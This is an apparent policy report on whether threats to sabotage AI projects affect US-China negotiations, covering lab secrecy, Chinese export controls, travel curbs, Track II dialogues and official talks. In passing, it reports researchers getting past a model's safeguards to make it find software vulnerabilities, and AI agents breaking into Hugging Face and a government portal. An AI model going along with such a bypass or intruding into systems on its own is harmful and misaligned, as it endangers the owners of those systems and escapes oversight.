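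Counts of papers are easy to make but hard to interpret. A laboratory could publish fifty papers on testing models and withhold the one that explains how it trains them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Such an embargo lowers the count for six months, and then the count recovers even though the laboratory is just as secretive. DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed account of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. The share of new models whose developers disclose the training compute would be a better measure.

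Open-weight models are easier to track because anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says this openness has won them trust and users abroad but lost them some revenue.

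China may now be changing course. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights, source code and training techniques of any model that meets one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- the model has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or use.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest was at about a fifth of it. Four models had passed the second threshold.

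China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, and open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* asks whether this will amount to extra paperwork or a new means of control. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters have had to register transfers since the day of the announcement. But on 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls themselves as a proposal.

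Companies had begun to adjust by then. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. This could briefly increase open releases, which an observer could mistake for a new policy of openness.

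### Staff and foreign users

China has tightened its limits on travel by AI staff several times. In early 2025 the authorities advised AI executives not to visit the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists the authorities' concerns as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the advice, also reported a fear that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Its report came out a few days before the MAIM proposal, so the advice cannot have been a response to the proposal.

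By 26 May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Its sources were anonymous and could not say how many people the rule covered. The limits then spread:

- Investment rules in force from 1 July restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
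- Rules in force from 15 September let the authorities bar people from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.
- By 29 September spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

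The stated aim throughout was to stop know-how from leaking. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, had increased fears of such leaks, and Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal. The sources did not directly link the travel limits to Manus.

Security clearances are the least well documented of these indicators. US totals of clearance holders do not show how many work on AI at private companies, and China publishes no comparable figures. Job advertisements that require a clearance are a faster substitute, but companies also post them to staff government contracts. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and such work often requires cleared staff.

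The best-documented limit on foreign users lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that, according to an American official, the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

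Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fortune (2026) reports that a Commerce letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

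Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It has an interest in saying so, but either way, the official concern was misuse. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order is almost useless as a sign of relations with China, because OpenAI had already blocked access from China in July 2024 and Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. The people who lost access in June were mostly Americans and citizens of friendly countries.

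### Why laboratories and governments close up

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why the risk of theft alone could produce most of this secrecy. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of insights would cut the compute a thief needs for the same work by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)). Stealing two years' worth would be equivalent to having eight times as many chips, if the thief could put the methods to use. Countries that are short of chips have the most reason to steal insights.

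Insights are also harder to guard than model weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers. Insights exist in code, messages and people's memories, and they can leak through a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. The study identifies 44 such routes, and the experts it consulted considered those involving people highly feasible even for weak adversaries. It describes five levels of protection. The lower levels are mostly good corporate practice. The top two can include isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

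China's travel limits are therefore close to what a government would choose if it feared only theft by a capable spy service. The limits may also hinder saboteurs, but China would probably impose them even if it didn't fear sabotage, so they are weak evidence that it does.

Secrecy has at least four common causes, and each one tends to close different things.

| Cause | What closes first | What can stay open | What would reopen it |
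|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Training methods, data and costs | Sales to foreigners | A rival publishing the same method |
| Fear of theft or copying | Methods, weights and staff contacts | The location of sites | Better security, or methods going out of date |
| Danger of misuse | Harmful abilities, such as hacking | The rest of the model, and access for vetted users | Better safeguards |
| Fear of sabotage | Locations, training schedules, suppliers and fault records | Scientific papers | A believable promise not to attack |

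The last column is often the most useful. A better filter ended the June suspension, but it would not have reassured a government that feared an attack on Anthropic's data centres.

The reasons given for China's October draft are mixed, and none involves sabotage. The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited keeping AI under human control and preventing attacks on critical infrastructure, while the analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state media report, stressed the outflow of core technology. Beijing may not separate security from the loss of technology, because Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

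A state that feared sabotage could keep publishing research, because most papers describe finished work. A saboteur needs to know where and when the next large training run will take place, and which faults would pass for accidents. Developers have sometimes published information about faults. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, most of them due to hardware. A saboteur with such figures could keep interruptions within the normal rate. If developers stopped reporting faults and schedules after an explicit threat but still published their methods, fear of sabotage would explain the change better than competition or fear of theft.

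The record to late 2026 looks more like the reverse. Laboratories have withheld methods and restricted their staff, while the locations of large sites have stayed public, including that of Huawei's campus at Horinger, which appears in local notices.

### The secrecy that damages talks

Governments can negotiate limits on things whose workings they keep secret. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, did not require either side to explain how its missiles worked. Each side could encrypt the data its missiles radioed to the ground during test flights, unless the encryption kept the other from verifying the treaty's limits.

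Inspectors verifying a limit on AI compute would need a list of large sites, the number and type of chips, and some record of large training runs, but not training methods, data or the names of researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies are most opaque about training data and training compute, and only training compute would matter to these inspectors. A developer that publishes nothing about its compute could still report it to an inspector in confidence, so public secrecy is weak evidence about whether a deal is possible.

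Secrecy harms talks when a state refuses, both privately and publicly, to share the information needed for verification. Observers cannot see a refusal until someone asks for the information. Rules written for other purposes could also accidentally block access to it. If the Chinese draft becomes law, a foreign inspector might need an export licence to see a model's source code. The interim registration rules cover sales, licences and takeovers, and would cover inspections only if the ministry added them.

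As with a refusal of inspections, the state's next offer is more informative than the concealment itself. All the probabilities in the table below are guesses, and the three hypotheses start equally likely. The probabilities in the last two rows are conditional on the first event having happened.

| Event | Probability if threats harm | If they help | If they do nothing | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
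| The state hides training schedules and fault records | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Harm 57%, help 34% |
| It then refuses every method of verification | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Harm 85%, help 8% |
| It offers a substitute, such as sealed sensors | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Harm 23%, help 69% |

Hiding schedules and fault records mainly suggests that the threat has had some effect, good or bad.

| Criterion | General secrecy | Concealment, then refusal to verify |
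|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Long, but it usually begins for other reasons | Weeks for missing schedules; a refusal comes only once talks reach verification |
| Reliability of observation | Good for open weights and foreign users, poor for travel and clearances | Poor for schedules, fair for a refusal, which negotiators may leak |
| Diagnosticity | A likelihood ratio close to 1 | About 10 for harm over help, on guessed figures |
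| Resistance to manipulation | Low, since silence costs little and releases serve marketing | Moderate, since a government may refuse at first in order to bargain |

### Openness under threat

A threatened state might also become more open about its AI projects, which would be the best early evidence that threats help negotiation prospects. The openness has to help the rival check something and leave the threatened state less protected. Open-weight releases don't qualify, because companies make them to win users, and a downloaded model contains no information about what else its developer is training.

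The state could begin by disclosing the information that would help a saboteur least. It might first confirm the location and power of large sites that satellites can already see, then report its chip totals and the compute behind finished models to the other government in confidence. After that it could disclose the dates of large training runs, at first only once they had ended, since a saboteur needs the dates in advance but a verifier can often use them afterwards. Finally, it could let foreign experts monitor one run while it was under way.

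The threatening state would have to respond at each stage, for example by promising not to attack declared sites. If it gave nothing in return for the first two disclosures, the other state could stop disclosing without having lost much. Observers would also have to watch for a government that opens one harmless site and hides the rest.

Libya opened up in this way in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi's government approached British intelligence in March, as the invasion of Iraq was about to begin. In October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and British and American experts first visited Libyan weapons sites the same month. Gaddafi publicly gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December. The visits were an excellent early sign, but only the governments involved knew about them for two months.

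Scholars disagree about how much the threat of force contributed to Libya's disarmament. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), credit a combination of credible force, limited demands and reciprocal concessions, and note that sanctions had hurt Libya's economy. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. A government that considers opening its AI projects under threat will probably know this history and want promises that outlast the leaders who make them.

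## Unofficial expert dialogues

Because Track II talks commit nobody, a government wondering whether to open its AI projects to a rival can try out the idea there first. These talks might therefore change before official ones do. Organisers usually announce when and where a meeting was held and what it covered, which gives outsiders a dated record. But outsiders rarely learn what anyone said, and most accounts of what the talks achieved come from people who took part.

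### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run the best-documented series. According to CISS, the two teams first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and held three of their next four rounds online. By February 2026 they had held 14 rounds, about one every six months. CISS (2026) reports that attendance grew from more than 20 people in October 2021 to over 40 at the fourteenth round, in Munich. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders and says the teams meet in neutral countries.

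Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defence in the Biden administration, has led the American team in recent years. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, chaired the Chinese side. Other participants are closer to current work on AI. CISS (2023) records that Michael Sellitto of Anthropic moderated a session at the eighth round, in Milan, and that Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology helped to close it.

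Several participants described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Early on, the American and Chinese sides each wrote memos about the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, explained that if each country believes the other is ignoring such failures, both have a reason to skip safeguards and hurry. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

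The main published product is a glossary. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (CISS, 2024) reports that by early 2024 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and that they had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that each side had released three reports on terminology by June 2026. A treaty would need agreed definitions, but scholars wrote this glossary, and it doesn't commit either government to anything.

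### Other dialogues, and the record since 2025

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from many countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The participants publish statements of what they agreed. In their Venice statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they call for incident reporting and suggest that countries could use trade as pressure by making access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

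The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, helps run a dialogue on the digital economy that publishes an agreed text and a list of delegates. In October 2025, according to its *Consensus Agreement* (2025), the delegates discussed chips, AI and ways for the two governments to communicate more. The *Consensus Agreement* from the previous round attributed the growing separation between the two countries' technology industries to both governments' security and economic worries.

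Some meetings involve officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, took part in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026. CISS (2025) describes an online meeting with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supports exchanges with the United States, describes a meeting in Beijing on nuclear stability.

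| Date | Dialogue | Place | AI subjects that the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 February 2025 | Brookings and Tsinghua, round 12 | Munich | Classifying risks; AI in military command |
| 3 April 2025 | Carnegie and Tsinghua | Online | Cooperation and competition; AI in developing countries |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS | Shanghai | AI systems that don't do what people intend |
| 28–31 October 2025 | Digital economy, round 8 | Beijing | AI and chips |
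| 15–16 November 2025 | Brookings and Tsinghua, round 13 | Dubai | Loss of control; AI and nuclear weapons |
| 16–17 December 2025 | Strategic security and stability, round 3 | Beijing | AI and nuclear security |
| 11–12 February 2026 | Brookings and Tsinghua, round 14 | Munich | Loss of control; misuse by non-state groups |
| 25 August 2026 | Track 1.5, third meeting | Beijing | Cooperation on AI |

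The Brookings and Tsinghua teams left nine months between their twelfth and thirteenth rounds. The MAIM proposal came out soon after the twelfth, but the gap is weak evidence of a reaction to it. Other dialogues met during the gap, and the Carnegie meeting went ahead even though President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before. The two teams had also met only once between April 2022 and September 2023, so at least one earlier gap was about as long.

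Organisers probably don't announce every meeting. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, as saying that she had joined several "very substantive" Track II discussions in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. The article doesn't name the organisers, so outsiders can't date or check the meetings.

### What participants say they achieved

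Participants' largest claim is that these dialogues helped bring about the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl said the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on this point. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told KPBS that years of quiet Track II work had made the statement possible.

Outsiders can confirm that the unofficial discussions took place before China agreed to keep a human in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not that they led to the agreement. The United States had already made that commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so at most the experts could have helped to persuade China. To show that they did, someone would need to know who briefed Xi and what he thought of the briefing.

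Beijing cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, says that American officials used Track II meetings to suggest how senior the renewed talks should be and what they should cover, then negotiated the details officially. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts. Beran is in a good position to know how officials used the unofficial discussions, but when she gave this account she was about to become president of the National Committee, which runs several such dialogues.

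If Beran is right, the ideas began inside the American government, and the experts passed them on. That makes a new proposal at a Track II meeting harder to interpret, because it may be a scholar's own idea or an offer that a government is not ready to make openly. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability".

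Participants can also misremember. Meserole recalled that a few years passed before the project published anything, but CISS dates its first release to December 2020, 14 months after the first round. This error is harmless, but claims about influence also rely on memory and usually can't be checked against a dated record.

### Pugwash and Dartmouth

The Cold War is a longer test of whether such meetings survive bad relations and whether governments use their ideas. Scientists from both blocs began the Pugwash conferences in 1957, and the American editor Norman Cousins started the Dartmouth conferences between prominent Americans and Soviets in 1960.

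Both groups kept meeting when relations were bad. The third Dartmouth conference was under way in Massachusetts when the Cuban missile crisis became public in October 1962, and the participants decided to carry on. Both groups also met in 1984, while nuclear talks were suspended after the Soviet walkout. Official talks did resume, as the 1984 meetings might have suggested, but both groups had also met in the years before the walkout, and it happened anyway.

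The Dartmouth conferences lapsed between July 1964 and January 1969. James Voorhees connects this gap with the Vietnam War in *Dialogue Sustained* (2002). During the gap, Washington and Moscow negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed it in July 1968. So even a break of more than four years in a respected dialogue did not mean that arms control had failed.

Some ideas from Pugwash reached governments. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The 1963 test ban treaty didn't use the stations because it still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

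Agreement on missile defence took longer. In 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, told a Pugwash conference in India that missile defences would drive the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems when he met Lyndon Johnson in June 1967, and an observer then would have had good reason to think the argument had failed. The Soviet Union nevertheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

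In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traced these episodes through Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews. He found that foreign scientists and their Soviet colleagues had the most effect when they could reach the top leader, because few people in such a centralised system could block the decision. His documents are better evidence than participants' memories. But Soviet missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, which might have been enough on its own to change Soviet leaders' minds.

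Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (RAND, 2007) used interviews and meeting records to study dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. It found that they changed participants' views more readily than they changed official policy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers of AI dialogues, drawing on similar events, the Track II literature and its authors' experience. The advice is useful for planning a meeting but doesn't measure a meeting's influence. A convincing measurement would compare similar disputes with and without dialogues. That is difficult because organisers and funders tend to choose disputes where they already see some chance of progress.

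### Why a cutoff says more than another meeting

An unofficial meeting costs only a few dozen air fares and hotel rooms, so a government that has lost interest in a deal can still let its scholars attend. The scholars may even meet more often because official talks have failed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the official AI dialogue met in May 2024 and then not again for more than two years. Meetings between the Brookings and Tsinghua teams were on average six and a half months apart up to February 2024, and just under five months apart over the next two years.

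Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs its own Track II talks, told KPBS that such meetings can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot replace leadership from governments. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says it matters to have a "green light from the top in China", and treats official talks as the sign of one.

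Suppose we guess that the two teams' chance of meeting within a year of an explicit sabotage threat is 80% if threats harm negotiations, 90% if they help and 88% if they have no effect. If we start by considering the three hypotheses equally likely, learning that the teams met would lower the probability that threats harm negotiations only from 33% to 31%.

A government order not to attend is much more informative. Suppose the probability of such an order is 10% if threats harm negotiations, 1% if they help and 2% if they have no effect. After seeing the order, an observer who began by considering all three equally likely would put the probability of harm at 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 77%. One who began with 60% on "no effect" and 20% on each of the others would put it at 59%.

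Those figures apply only if the order concerns American dialogues on AI and comes soon after the threat. CISS also runs a similar dialogue with Europeans, which can serve as a comparison. Its fifth round took place in Munich on 10 February 2026, the day before the American round began (CISS, 2026). If Chinese experts stopped meeting Americans about AI but kept meeting Europeans, a change in China's travel rules or CISS's budget would not explain it well, though a quarrel over chips or Taiwan still might. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said in 2025 that more sanctions make the talks more difficult.

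It is hard to find out who ordered a cancellation, because organisers who hope to meet again would rather blame scheduling than embarrass a ministry. A funding cut can also be a political decision. Reuters reported in June 2024 that American and Chinese scholars had resumed unofficial nuclear talks that March, five years after Washington withdrew the funding.

Observers would also take a long time to notice a silent cutoff. CISS has announced recent rounds between four days and about three weeks after they ended, but no one makes an announcement when a round doesn't take place. Since gaps of nine months have proved harmless, an observer would have little reason to worry before the tenth month.

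### Smaller signs inside the talks

Who attends could change before a dialogue is cut off. Refused visas are hard to spot in the Brookings and Tsinghua series because the teams usually meet in third countries. They are easier to spot in the digital economy dialogue, which met in Washington in 2024 and Beijing in 2025, so each side has needed the other's visas.

Withdrawals by officials, military scholars or laboratory staff would be stronger evidence, but published names don't reliably reveal them. Zhu Qichao appears in CISS's accounts of the fifth and eighth rounds but not in the list of 17 Chinese team members that CISS published in April 2024. Zhu may still have been a member, because the list ends by mentioning a few important members who "prefer not to be identified". Sellitto appears in accounts of the eighth, tenth and twelfth rounds but not the next two, though CISS names hardly anyone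 in its accounts of those two.

So far the teams have added technical subjects. In 2021 they worked on definitions and crises involving AI weapons. By 2026 the agenda included methods of keeping AI systems under control. That subject would be among the first to be dropped if either government began to fear that technical discussion helped saboteurs. A switch from technical subjects to general principles soon after an explicit threat would deserve attention even if attendance stayed the same.

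Chinese participants could also start to complain about sabotage threats. In her essay in the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian criticises export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances, but doesn't mention threats to disable AI projects. CISS's short accounts of the November 2025 and February 2026 rounds don't mention them either. This is modest evidence that the threats have had no effect, although participants may have raised them in private. A public complaint would show that participants had noticed the threats, but not whether China had become more or less willing to negotiate.

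The most encouraging sign would be a government adopting an idea from the talks. Xiao's essay also proposed stronger communication about major AI incidents, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. But scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice had called for incident reporting two years earlier, as had many others, so it is impossible to credit any one dialogue. An official text that repeated the glossary's wording on "loss of control" would be much easier to trace. The adoption would be connected to deterrence only if the idea also dealt with sabotage, as a promise not to attack declared AI sites would.

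| Criterion | The meetings continue | A government stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Very little, since they continue in good times and bad | Possibly months; days to notice if someone announces it, ten months or so if nobody does |
| Reliability of observation | Good for dates and places, poor for content and attendance | Poor, because organisers have reason to give another cause |
| Diagnosticity | A likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for help over harm, on guessed figures | About 10 for harm over help, on guessed figures |
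| Resistance to manipulation | Low, since a meeting is cheap | Moderate, since a government can cancel for show and return later |

### What organisers could publish

Organisers could make this record much more useful without revealing what anyone said. The National Committee's delegate lists show that some participants are willing to appear by name. For those who aren't, organisers could publish the number of people from governments, armed forces and AI laboratories at each round, along with the agenda and any subjects removed since the last round.

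It would also help if the organisers gave the planned date of the next round and, if they missed it, a reason from a short fixed list, such as money, scheduling, visas or a government's instruction. A Chinese institute may not be free to choose the last reason, and an American one may prefer not to. Each side could therefore give its answer separately to a third party, such as the foundation that pays for the meetings, which would publish only whether the two answers matched. If one side chose scheduling and the other visas, outsiders would see that the answers differed and know to ask further questions.

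## Official talks, hotlines and disclosure of incidents

Only official talks can bind a government, so changes in them should be better evidence about negotiation prospects than changes in unofficial talks. The US and China have held very few official talks on AI. Between 2024 and 2026 they went from one unsuccessful meeting to an agreed dialogue and an incident channel, and the reported reasons for this change have little to do with sabotage threats.

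### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Their account may favour the Americans, but China's foreign ministry also said afterwards that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

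Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. They held that view before anyone had proposed MAIM, so hearing it from a Chinese negotiator in future would not by itself show that sabotage threats had caused it. Geneva is still the best example in the official record of pressure hindering talks, though that pressure came from chip controls, not sabotage threats.

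In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders said. For example, the newspaper's version would rule out an AI system that sorts radar data for the officers who advise a president, while the leaders' version would allow it.

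Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Official AI talks then lapsed until 2026. Hendrycks and his co-authors published their proposal ten months after the Geneva meeting, well into this gap. A change of government in Washington explains most of the rest of the gap.

### The thaw of 2026

In May 2026, as Donald Trump prepared to visit Beijing, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were exploring an emergency channel for AI but had not decided what form it would take. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later, the two governments agreed to hold such talks. Mehta may well have been right about opinion in Washington, but it was a poor guide to the decision because a few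 people around the president made it.

The new talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the announcement by China's commerce ministry. The two countries' chief trade negotiators, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chaired the talks.

If the same officials run both the trade talks and the AI talks, a later breakdown is harder to interpret. A quarrel over tariffs could end the AI dialogue too, and the trade talks would no longer serve as a comparison. A separate incident channel would restore the comparison if it didn't depend on the trade negotiators.

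At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is no evidence that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the sense that worries supporters of MAIM. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

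Bessent described his plans for the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. On the ladder of outcomes, the two governments had clearly reached contact but only partly reached an agreed agenda.

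Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said both countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human control of military decisions. The American state broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The Czech site Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

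The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major military actions". The first wording would require a person to approve each target that a drone selects, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave the targets to software. A later Chinese text that mentioned military decisions would confirm that there was a shared understanding, and its wording would show which one.

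Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If they are set up, the guardrails could be the verifiable limit that counts as success in negotiations. So far Trump has only mentioned them at a press briefing, and he has also sworn to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

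### The round due in November

The best evidence of a date is a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue to begin"). It says the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it within the framework of the trade talks. The report was published before that date and names no official as the source for it. Whether the round took place is unconfirmed.

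The Shenzhen summit may have counted as the promised exchange, since the American text required only that one take place by November. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The description appeared beside an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"). An editor may have copied the description from the September announcement, so it is weak evidence that the dialogue had not yet happened.

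China's commerce ministry publicly mentioned the September dialogue within about a week of holding it. If it did the same for a meeting on 27 November, an announcement would have come by about 4 December. No announcement by then would suggest a postponement. A short postponement wouldn't mean much, because officials might have preferred to hold the round in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

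A confirmed second round of talks would be more informative than the first, because the Geneva dialogue also began amid high hopes but met only once in that form.

Military talks can help show whether a delay in the AI talks reflects worse relations overall. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and agreed on topics for 2027. If the AI round has slipped while these meetings went ahead, worse overall relations are unlikely to be the reason. However, the military talks have also had delays. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, because American officials disagree among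 themselves.

### What moved the two governments

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the May 2026 discussions. Experts saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into banks, hospitals and government databases. By September the main worry was AI agents acting on their own. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("US and China to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen") reports that Bessent linked the emergency line to the risk of runaway agents. Months earlier, agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government portal.

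None of these accounts mentions a threat to sabotage AI projects. The timing also counts against deterrence as the cause. The MAIM proposal had been public for 14 months before the May discussions, and no official dialogue took place in that time. Jacob Stokes's report on disabling Chinese AI projects came out in September, four months after officials began discussing a channel.

A supporter of MAIM could reply that Mythos made the threat of sabotage clear without anyone stating it. Both governments could work out that a model able to break into a hospital can perhaps break into a data centre. This is possible, and neither government would be eager to admit it. But if fear of sabotage had driven the talks, somebody would probably have raised the protection of AI facilities. The subjects officials have named are tests before release, runaway agents and human control.

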